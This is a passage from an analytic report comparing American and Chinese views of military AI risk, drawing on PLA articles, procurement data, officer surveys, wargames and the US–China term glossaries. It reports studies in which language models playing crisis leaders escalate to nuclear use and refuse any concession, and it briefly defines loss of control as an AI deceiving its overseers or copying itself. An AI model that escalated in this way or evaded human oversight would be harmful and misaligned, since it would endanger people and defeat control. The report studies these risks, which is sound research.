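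Another difficulty is that some of these articles are about the American military. In at least a dozen notes, Bresnick cites Zeng Zilin's article on American efforts to adopt AI as a source for problems including weak explanations, poor robustness and scarce data. Zeng may have been using the United States to safely discuss problems that China shares, summarising American documents, or pointing out an opponent's weaknesses. Bresnick observes that Chinese doubts about trustworthiness largely match the Pentagon's, but this may be partly because Chinese authors read what the Pentagon publishes.

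### Earlier and later writing

CSET's 2020 study covered 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 and found many of the same worries, including adversarial examples, vulnerable command systems and unintended escalation. The Chinese authors especially feared that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences or leave Beijing too little time to respond to an attack, and they cited an American anti-ship missile, the AGM-158C, as a reason. They also tended to overestimate American capabilities, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans believed that the Soviet Union had more missiles than it did.

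The 2020 study examined how AI would affect military power and stability, while Bresnick looked for obstacles to Chinese adoption. This difference in focus could explain why the earlier study found Chinese authors fearing American AI and Bresnick found them doubting China's own, even if nobody had changed their mind.

The articles Bresnick reviewed end in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They discuss neural networks and image recognition, but he reports nothing in them about the invented facts and flattering answers that users now associate with the large language models behind such chatbots. The articles are therefore a dated guide to what the PLA thinks could go wrong with the AI it is now buying.

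Takagi (2025) read more than 370 PLA Daily articles for *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* He found high expectations for AI in decision-making, uncrewed weapons and psychological operations, along with warnings about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. Because PLA Daily is an official newspaper, its articles are probably closer to an approved view than those in a technical journal, and less likely to include embarrassing details.

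The RAND review by Wang and colleagues used articles published in 16 journals and newspapers from January 2024 to July 2025 (RAND, 2026). They found that the main difficulty was getting sensors, networks and weapons to work together, and concluded that integrating them might create weaknesses an adversary could exploit. This finding fits the earlier complaints about standards and data links.

*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) reviews Chinese writing on AI and nuclear weapons. The analysts Yuan cites fear that AI could help an enemy find China's nuclear forces, leave leaders less time to decide, or produce a false assessment from poor data. Because neither side can see how the other's AI reaches its conclusions, each may also misjudge what the other will do in a crisis. At least three of the articles he draws on here are also in Bresnick's collection, so the two studies are not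 fully independent. Yuan is also careless in places. His only support for one claim about an arms race is a footnote reading "Chinese sources here", apparently a placeholder he never replaced.

Yuan cites one article on newer technology, a 2026 piece in the journal *Military Digest* about how generative AI could "empower" future warfare. He cites it for the view that such models can produce information for decisions and help commanders follow a changing battle. PLA Daily's June 2026 warning about sycophancy suggests that some military writers have also considered the models' faults. But two articles are far too few to establish what the PLA thinks, and no published study appears to have examined PLA writing on large language models systematically.

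### What the PLA buys

The best public evidence of what the PLA buys comes from contract award notices and requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The award notices name the companies and institutes that won contracts, and the requests for proposals describe what the PLA wanted.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 award notices related to AI. The 2,090 notices that listed a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. That total is a tiny part of Chinese military spending, and the collection leaves out classified contracts, so it cannot show how much the PLA spends on AI.

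At least one of the contracts went to each of 1,560 organisations. State firms such as CETC, the maker of the Atlas swarm, were among the largest winners. Of the 338 organisations with two or more contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although the study reports it as 16 percent.

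The requests give more detail about the AI itself. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) assembled more than 9,000 of them, using keywords and a language model to pick out those related to AI. They had the model translate the documents, then read a large subset and checked the Chinese originals. Their report focuses on command, intelligence, communications, cyber operations and targeting.

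The PLA asked for software to find submarines, track satellites and direct more than 80 aircraft at once. It also asked for a system that would gather news and social media posts to predict unrest and political tension. Some requests called for DeepSeek's models. Others concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. One was for a library of samples for replacing faces in video, and another was for a tool to detect replaced faces.

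Outsiders cannot check most of these examples. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers left out references to individual requests because of their sensitivity. The collection contains no classified requests or major weapons systems. The researchers did not count requests by type, so a striking request may be one of hundreds or the only one of its kind. A request also does not show that anyone built the product, that it worked, or that a unit used it.

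### Whether it buys what its authors warn against

The following comparison sets complaints reported by Bresnick beside purchases and requests described by McFaul and colleagues and Probasco and colleagues.

| Subject | Complaints in articles, 2020–2022 | PLA requests and purchases, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Hard to combine data from different sensors | Software to merge satellite, drone, sonar and other data |
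| Undersea detection | Underwater sensors too weak | Tools to recognise submarines and small underwater targets |
| Networks | Intruders could corrupt data or algorithms | Tools to detect intruders and trace attacks |
| Drone communications | Links slow, fragile and easy to jam | Swarm networks and methods to resist jamming |
| Decision support | Users cannot explain its advice and may rely on it too much | Tools to predict events, plan operations and find targets |
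| Testing | Standards inadequate; parts need tests alone and together | Some testing technology; many projects due in three to six months |

The PLA appears to be buying remedies for the weaknesses its authors described in sensors, networks and communications. This is some evidence that the journals reflect real military priorities. It doesn't show that the articles influenced anyone, since authors and purchasing officials may have followed the same five-year plan. In an earlier study of contracts, CSET had also expected the PLA to keep investing in ways to disrupt American information systems and erode the American undersea advantage.

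The PLA is seeking decision-support systems, which some authors warned about. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA hopes these systems will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. CSET's 2020 study listed limited technical knowledge among service members as an obstacle to using AI. A commander with little training may gain the most from good advice but is also poorly equipped to notice when the advice is wrong. Human control may therefore be weak if the PLA relies on such a commander to provide it.

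The journal authors would not necessarily object to the purchases. Bresnick found that they generally favoured developing military AI despite the dangers, because they thought it offered the PLA its best chance of winning. An engineer who says a targeting model is unreliable today may still want the PLA to pay for a better one.

Deadlines of three to six months seem very short for the layered testing that some authors recommended, but many of the contracts were small and probably paid for prototypes. Building a cheap prototype quickly can be a good way to find faults before anyone fields the system. It would be dangerous for units to use prototypes without further testing, and the procurement documents cannot show whether this happened.

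It is also unclear how much the PLA spends on making AI trustworthy. McFaul and colleagues' collection includes testing technology, but they do not say how much the PLA bought. Some requests set demanding standards. Buyers of facial-recognition cameras asked for fewer than one "erroneous capture" in 10 million, and the deepfake detector had to come with three sets of benchmark data. Probasco and colleagues quote no comparable error limit for targeting software, but they were not looking for safety requirements. Such limits may appear in parts of the requests they did not quote or in classified specifications.

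The PLA wants both AI that follows world events through public news and social media and tools for making deepfakes. The AI system behind the American near-boarding of a Chinese ship also drew partly on public sources. If both militaries' software draws on the same online sources, a fake made for one audience could end up in another military's assessment of a crisis. Neither set of documents directly addresses this problem. Journal authors warned that an adversary could contaminate training data, but Bresnick does not report any who discussed contamination by their own side.

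China's diplomatic papers do not mention a fear that AI might weaken party control of the army. Bresnick does not report this fear in the journals either, but he left out concerns about personnel and operational concepts, and censors might not allow the subject. The PLA's purchase requests show interest in using AI for control, including tools to check phones for gambling, illegal images and unapproved connections to foreign websites. Probasco and colleagues think some of the targets may be soldiers, although they could not always tell who the targets were.

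### How far to trust the articles

Deliberate deception is probably a minor problem. Bresnick thinks authors are unlikely to mislead other Chinese experts on purpose, and a false complaint about Chinese sensors would be an inefficient way to fool the Pentagon. Authors may know that foreigners read them, especially since CSET began publishing such studies in 2020, but most have more to gain from impressing a Chinese editor or employer.

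Those domestic incentives can also distort what the sources say. One of Bresnick's main sources on sensors is the vice-chairman of an industry alliance, who complains about their quality and calls for a government policy to fund the companies that make them. CETC's laboratory for data links is among the most common author affiliations in the journals, and the company is one of the largest winners of AI contracts. The complaints could still be true, since people who build data links should know their weaknesses. But these people also benefit if the PLA spends more on data links, so their claims about the problem's urgency deserve more doubt than their descriptions of how a link fails.

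Academic careers can have a similar effect. Xi Jinping has made intelligentization a priority, so an author has reason to write about AI and to present its problems as solvable. A paper arguing that the PLA should abandon a popular programme would be riskier to write than one recommending more research. The journals may therefore contain many articles that propose remedies for AI's faults and few that argue against using AI at all. One article that Bresnick cites does urge caution in applying military AI, but in a discussion of how the American military strikes targets.

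Bresnick notes that authors may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications. Censorship probably affects some subjects more than others. An author can report a sensor's faults without blaming a general, but an article about commanders ignoring test results would be much more sensitive. The surviving complaints could therefore understate the PLA's technical problems, and they are an even poorer guide to problems with leadership or command.

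Secrecy also limits what the journals can show, because many authors have no access to advanced systems and those who do would be unlikely to describe them in public. Someone reading the journals could conclude that the PLA lacks a capability it already has, or miss a serious failure because only people with clearances know about it.

The articles also do not show whether senior commanders agreed with them, although a lecturer who writes one may train future officers or advise a procurement office. Senior agreement was already uncertain before the January 2026 removals changed the PLA's top leadership. Researchers can use surveys to ask officers the same question directly, while journals contain only what someone chose to write and an editor agreed to print.

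The articles are fairly strong evidence that some people close to the PLA have technical doubts about military AI and can discuss many of them openly. The articles are little help in judging how common these doubts are or what a Chinese commander would do with a doubtful recommendation in a crisis.

### Fear of losing and fear of a shared disaster

Many of the worries in these articles are about falling behind or failing in battle, rather than about safety risks that both countries share. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a Chinese author would be pleased to learn that the Americans had the same problem. The author probably would be pleased about a shortage of training data, a poor underwater sensor or a drone link that is easy to jam. The author would not be pleased about a false alarm in an American nuclear warning system, because China could be the victim of the response.

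By this test, most of the complaints about data, sensors and communications concern effectiveness. The authors sometimes treat deceiving sensors as an advantage for one side and a weakness for the other. They praise Chinese hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and can manoeuvre, for flying in ways that confuse American radar and infrared sensors, and they worry that an enemy could deceive China's sensors too. But if the sensors also warn of a nuclear attack, confusing them could endanger both countries.

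Warnings about unintended escalation and the spread of AI weapons to terrorists are closer to shared concerns, since both countries could suffer from either. The possibility that American AI might find and destroy China's nuclear forces is only partly a shared concern. A Chinese author wants those forces to survive for China's sake, while many American planners would like to be able to find them. But the United States would also be in danger if fear of losing them led Beijing to use them early.

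Testing does not fit neatly into either group. A PLA engineer may want better tests so that a missile hits more American ships, and the same tests may reveal that the missile sometimes attacks a ferry. This work can reduce a danger to both sides even if the engineer doesn't care about American safety. But the engineer may be reluctant to share the results, because they would also show an opponent how to defeat the missile.

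Fear of falling behind can increase the danger to both sides by giving each a reason to spend less time looking for faults. CSET's 2020 study found that Chinese experts often used the American lead, which they tended to overestimate, to justify faster research and more investment. Officials in Washington have used fear of China in much the same way.

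## Surveys, wargames and experiments on officers and models

Researchers have asked American officers how much they trust AI and have tested how American cadets use its advice. No one appears to have published a comparable study of PLA officers. The surveys that include Chinese respondents cover the general public.

### What American officers trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against a peer adversary. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved, to estimate how much each one affected trust. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to between zero and one.

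Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest death toll than when no more than two civilians died. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China had also adopted the technology made no measurable difference, although one officer worried that if China had the technology, it might also have found ways to counter it.

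Lushenko's earlier summary of the results in *Trust but verify* (2024) describes service members as questioning the merits of working with such machines. This seems slightly too pessimistic, since even the fully autonomous systems scored above the middle of the scale.

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, and he argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war. But the survey described equipment on land, in the air or in space, and its results in battle. An officer who trusts a precise targeting system might not trust similar software to advise a president on whether to fight. Escalation, the danger that Chinese diplomats put first, was not among the nine features, so the survey cannot show how much American officers worry about it.

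The results describe only officers at two American colleges, who rated systems on paper without the fear or lack of sleep that a crisis would bring. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) examines the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. Researchers have also studied Australian and Korean soldiers, but Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, another of Lushenko's articles, calls those studies mostly descriptive and not about trust.

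### The same task in nine countries

People may say they distrust AI and still follow its advice, so Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested behaviour in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States and China, though the Chinese sample covered only city residents. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

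Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these rates measure reliance more than bias, because some of the advice people followed was correct.

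The published analysis adjusts for differences between countries but does not compare how much Americans and Chinese relied on the AI. The data would probably allow that comparison.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. Those percentages appear to include rounds where the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

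The cadets also took into account how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when its testing was described as unfinished. The public barely distinguished between the two. Relying on such descriptions is sensible if they are true, but it could mislead an officer whose superiors describe a hurriedly tested system as fully tested.

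Kahn and colleagues found no such gap in algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it deserves trust. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of rounds and the public in 45 percent. These figures may be inflated, because the analysis seems to include rounds where a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Based on the study's other numbers, cadets received AI advice in about 520 easy rounds, and the analysis counts 516, nearly all of them.

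It is also hard to attribute the cadets' advantage to military training. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The cadets may have tried harder, and adjusting for practice scores would only partly correct for that. The public sample came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, when people had less experience with AI than when the cadets took it three years later. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Someone who catches a wrong answer in a ten-round exercise might also miss one late in a shift spent approving hundreds of targets.

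### What surveys of the Chinese public can show

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than the others did. But information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. The similar reactions are probably a more reliable finding than the higher Chinese support, which may partly reflect how people in one country use a rating scale or what they feel safe telling a pollster.

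*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, has more detail on Chinese opinion. About 900 Chinese respondents rated military uses of AI from 1, completely inappropriate, to 7, extremely appropriate. The average rating was 5.50 for analysing satellite images, 5.41 for identifying possible air strike targets, and 4.98 for a defensive system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. On a similar scale of agreement, they gave an average of 5.49 to the statement that machines must never decide whether a person lives or dies without human control. The averages don't show whether the same people endorsed both the autonomous system and the rule against it. Some may not have thought of "enemy units" as people, and others may tend to agree with any survey statement.

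Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Opinions changed when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that another country was already working on them. Chinese adoption did not change the answers of the officers Lushenko surveyed, but he had asked whether they trusted a system rather than whether their country should build it.

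The *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also found that Chinese respondents believe the United States is trying to contain their country. Many Chinese participants would probably bring that belief to any scenario about an American weapon.

None of these people can stand in for PLA officers. If the West Point result is right, cadets accept wrong advice about half as often as civilians of the same age, so civilians may be a poor guide to soldiers in China too. Without a PLA sample, anyone comparing how the two militaries perceive AI risks has to set American surveys against Chinese journal articles, such as those CSET collected, or against the views of Chinese civilians. Any difference or similarity could then come from the method, from the difference between soldiers and civilians, or from what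 each group feels free to admit. The surveys can show that American officers care about civilian deaths, but not that they care more than Chinese officers do.

### Experts and models in a Taiwan Strait crisis

Wargames come closer than surveys to the decisions that worry both governments. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a wargame with 214 people from universities, government, the military and intelligence agencies. The players formed 48 teams and advised a fictional US president on a crisis set in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels faced an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait.

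In the first move, each team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they varied how much training its crew had. In the second move, the teams learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the militia. They then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

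China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically detectable effect. This is surprising, because precision clearly mattered to the officers in Lushenko's survey. Perhaps people who say they care about accuracy pay less attention to it when a fleet is in danger. But with only 48 teams, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

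Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models simulate whole teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the human teams did for 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. These counts weight all actions equally, although gathering intelligence is a smaller step than opening fire. In trials where the briefing included the president's priorities (protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation, in that order), GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they did.

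### Newer models in nuclear crises

Those models are now out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to match what they did. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

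| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of battlefield nuclear strikes | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, in games without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, in games with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The percentages come from few games. GPT-5.2's 14 percent represents two cases of all-out war, both caused by the accident rule after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes describe these outcomes as choices, so even the designer of a simulation can lose track of which actions were accidents. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

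Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It reached the level of battlefield nuclear strikes in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may steer models away from conceding, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, since every game produced a winner.

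Companies have released newer models since, and researchers have widened the tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English and asks whether another language's cultural associations could make a model more restrained.

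Neither Payne nor Lamparth and colleagues tested a Chinese model. An article on the national-security website War on the Rocks briefly mentions research in which some models, including one from DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. The article's single sentence on this research does not specify the model version, the scenario or how often the models recommended nuclear options. The finding is relevant because some PLA purchase requests named DeepSeek's models, but the PLA might use a different version, give it different instructions or keep it away from nuclear decisions.

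### From a game to a headquarters

The War on the Rocks article uses this research to support a warning that AI advice could push leaders towards escalation. The worry is reasonable, but Payne's games test what some models choose when they are the leader and nobody can overrule them. In a headquarters, a model would advise people who choose what to ask and can ignore the answer, so the danger depends on both how often the advice is bad and how often officers accept it. The West Point experiment provides evidence about acceptance, but only for pictures of aircraft. A more useful experiment would give officers escalatory advice from a model during a simulated crisis and count how often they followed it.

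The human wargame is also an imperfect guide to how real staffs would behave. Its players knew that no one would die, and they had never worked together as the president's advisers. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards the American perspective, and every team played the American side. The game therefore tested how a mostly American group of experts responds to two versions of China that the researchers wrote, not how Chinese officers would respond to the same misfire.

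### One scenario for both countries

Researchers could measure a difference in perception more directly than any existing study does by running the same scenario with American and Chinese participants. The aircraft task would be the easiest to start with, because Horowitz and Kahn already have answers from about 1,000 people in each country and could report them separately. A class at a Chinese military academy could then take the same test. The aircraft are invented, so participants would disclose few secrets, and they would find it harder to give a diplomatic answer when there is a right one than when asked for an opinion. But researchers would learn little about escalation from this task.

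The Taiwan Strait game is a better basis for that, with some changes. If Americans played the United States and Chinese participants played China, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the players' nationality or their role, so half of each national group should play each side. The designers could also invent two countries, as Payne did, which would be easier politically even if the players guessed which real countries these represented.

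Each player should begin by writing down what could go wrong, before seeing any list of risks or talking to teammates. A list would give both groups the same ideas, and in a discussion a senior officer might decide the answer for everyone else. These free answers are also the most likely to reveal a risk the designers had not thought of. Players would then rate how likely and how serious each risk was, and predict how the other country's players would rate it. Comparing the predictions with the actual ratings would show how accurately each side understood the other's views.

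The researchers should then randomly vary a few facts, such as the weapon's accuracy, whether a person approved the strike, and whether the other side's action was an accident. It would be most useful to compare how much each variation changes each group's ratings, because Americans and Chinese may use a seven-point scale differently. In Rosendorf's experiment, for example, publics differed in overall support but reacted alike to a risk.

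Translation could create a false difference between the American and Chinese results. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a question about unsafe AI might become a question about hackers. Independent translators should check the Chinese version by translating it back into English, and some bilingual players should be randomly assigned to the English or Chinese version. If a language model plays the opponent, it should use the same language in every game, because *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* cites evidence that models express different values in different languages.

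The test would also need more people than the original game. If about half of the players choose a certain action, and researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a national difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, the smallest gap they could detect with 24 teams from each country is nearly 40 percentage points. Using individual answers from 107 people in each country, which matches the original game's total of 214, would reduce that to about 19 points. Detecting a gap of 10 points would require almost 400 people from each country.

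Recruiting PLA officers would probably be the hardest part. Serving officers would need permission to take part, and they might give officially approved answers that researchers could mistake for a difference in perception. Retired officers and academy researchers may be easier to reach through unofficial dialogues. The organisers would need to recruit Americans of similar rank and experience in the same way, because differences between retired Chinese colonels and West Point cadets would reflect age and career as much as nationality.

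## Comparing the two sides term by term and risk by risk

American and Chinese officers have not yet worked through the same scenario, so the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two sides is a pair of glossaries. The American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue each published one in August 2024, defining largely the same terms. The American list is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese list is *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).

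### Why there are two lists

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, that the lack of shared definitions had limited how precisely the teams understood each other. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the work on terms in 2023, recalled that everyone agreed that AI's risks needed to be managed but kept facing the question of what those risks were.

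The lists were meant to show what each side means by a word. A single negotiated list would probably have done this badly, because negotiators often settle on wording vague enough for both sides to accept. China Daily nevertheless described the lists as a shared glossary.

At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 more terms, all related to risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The Americans added one more term in January 2026.

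Neither list is official. But the American experts took many definitions from Pentagon documents, and the Chinese experts drew on the PLA's dictionary of military terms and on China's 2022 working paper about autonomous weapons. The 14 Chinese contributors included two professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. This makes their list better evidence of military thinking than most think-tank papers, although they wrote it partly for foreigners.

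### Entries that differ

The American experts use the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The Chinese experts reproduce the 2022 working paper's five-feature test for unacceptable weapons, along with its warning that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. Their entry is closer to a negotiating position than to a description of a type of machine. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches is autonomous under the American definition but would probably be acceptable under the Chinese test. Delegates from the two sides could therefore agree to restrict autonomous weapons while having different weapons in mind.

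The American experts define trustworthy AI by whether people can justifiably rely on it, and they admit that nobody has a method for measuring users' trust. The Chinese experts start with human well-being, list technical qualities such as stability and predictability, and require AI to remain under human control. Both sides want transparency, but the Chinese experts add that it must not harm national interests. The Pentagon also keeps weapons data secret, so the two militaries may differ less in practice than the definitions suggest. Still, a Chinese official could cite the published definition to justify refusing to explain a failure.

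The entries on loss of control cover different events. For the Americans, it means people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one. Li's definition covers cases where people cannot effectively oversee the system and cases where it fails to do what they intended. If a targeting model mistook ferries for warships and its crew switched it off within a minute, Li could count this as a loss of control, but the American experts probably would not. A joint count of such incidents would be meaningless until the two sides agreed on which events to include.

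A less obvious difference is in how the two sides define a military decision. The American experts define a "decision point" as the moment when a commander or staff expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts' definition starts earlier, when a commander receives an order, works out what the superior wants and only then decides what the troops will do. One dictionary entry is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the centralised command that PLA Daily's writers thought too slow for drone warfare.

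### How both sides can keep "human control"

The Chinese experts point out that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. It is not the Pentagon's term either, as Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Brookings' experts had to take their definition of "meaningful human control" from a think-tank primer.

That definition has three parts. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure the action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing and the operators' training ensure effective control over its use. The definition in Tsinghua CISS's list is mostly about timing. A person confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

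Suppose a navy sends 20 armed drones to attack missile boats in a strait. An operator could approve every strike, or could watch the drones attack by themselves and halt them if something looked wrong. Or a commander could choose the area and the type of target before launch, and the drones could carry on alone after jamming cut the link.

An operator who approved every strike would satisfy both definitions, given enough information and time. Supervised drones would probably satisfy the American one, because it requires a decision about using the weapon and does not mention approval of each shot. They would fail the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the target before a strike. But the Chinese experts also define controllability as people's ability to supervise, suspend or terminate what a system does, and the working paper they quote accepts weapons that let people intervene at any time.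 Supervised drones meet both of these tests, so China could use them and still claim to have kept human control.

The drones that lose contact are a harder case. An American lawyer could argue that a commander who understood the drones and the strait made an informed decision before launch. Another could reply that effective control requires a way to stop them, and could cite the American entry on governability, which includes the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves. These drones would worry many people, but they seem to fall between the two categories in the Chinese scheme. They are not "acceptable", because nobody can intervene. They do not seem to be "unacceptable" either, because under the working paper an unacceptable weapon should have all five features, and these drones have three. They kill, act alone and cannot be recalled, but they still distinguish between targets and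 do not learn new behaviour.

Li's entry offers another way to claim control, because it suggests borrowing two legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If these tests applied to AI, a commander who had planned the mission could claim overall control of the drones even after losing contact. Lawyers could dispute whether the launch order was specific enough for effective control. Li does not say which test an AI-enabled weapon should meet.

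The rest of the Chinese list gives machines a large role. It describes an AI system that identifies a target, confirms that the laws of war permit an attack, and receives authority to act within set limits under human supervision. The corresponding American entries come from targeting manuals and do not mention AI, although American forces already use it for this work.

A joint statement in favour of human control would therefore rule out very little. To restrict particular weapons, it would have to specify which decisions a person must make, when, and whether that person must be able to stop the weapon afterwards. Neither side's experts propose giving up supervised autonomy, so a phrase as vague as "human control" may suit both sides.

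### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese engineers usually use the word *anquan* for both safety and security, which can cause misunderstandings even when the two sides agree. *Not All anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal by a computer scientist at Wuhan University, distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm. Safety is about a system harming its surroundings, and security is about threats in the surroundings harming the system. A self-driving car whose sensors perform poorly has a safety problem even though nothing has broken, while a car taken over by a hacker has a security problem.

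The two problems often combine. Zhao describes an attacker who gets past the checks on a car's software updates and changes how its sensors respond. This security failure makes the car unsafe. Reviewers who know only that the car has an *anquan* problem might recheck the list of hazards without asking who could attack it and how. A military example would be a drone that hits a ferry. Its training images may have contained no ferries, or an enemy may have tampered with them, and a Chinese report could describe either as an *anquan* failure. Adding more data would address the missing images, but it would not help if an enemy is corrupting the data.

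Zhao writes that Chinese engineers know the difference between accidents and attacks but have no convenient way to record it in titles, forms and checklists. He wants them to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word associated with guarding people and buildings, for security. He proposed this in May 2026, so it is too early to know whether anyone will follow it.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and they do not always choose well. Li's entry recommends *anquan* guardrails against data leaks and hostile prompts, which are mostly security problems, but the English version calls them "safety guardrails". The English version also warns of what terrorists could learn about weapons "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese.

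*Anquan* can also refer to the security of the regime. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, which its English version translated as "AI safety and security". Some Western researchers took the pledge as a sign that Chinese and American developers had similar worries. Alex Colville disagrees in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He points to Chinese standards from March 2025 that list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standards treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

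Colville is right that the shared word can hide a large difference, but the political meaning does not exclude the others. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Chinese requirements for generative AI that cover political content and also require developers to be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. American experts share the concern about deception and copying. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their findings cannot show how common such worries are, and they left military uses to later research.

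### Documents coded for overlap

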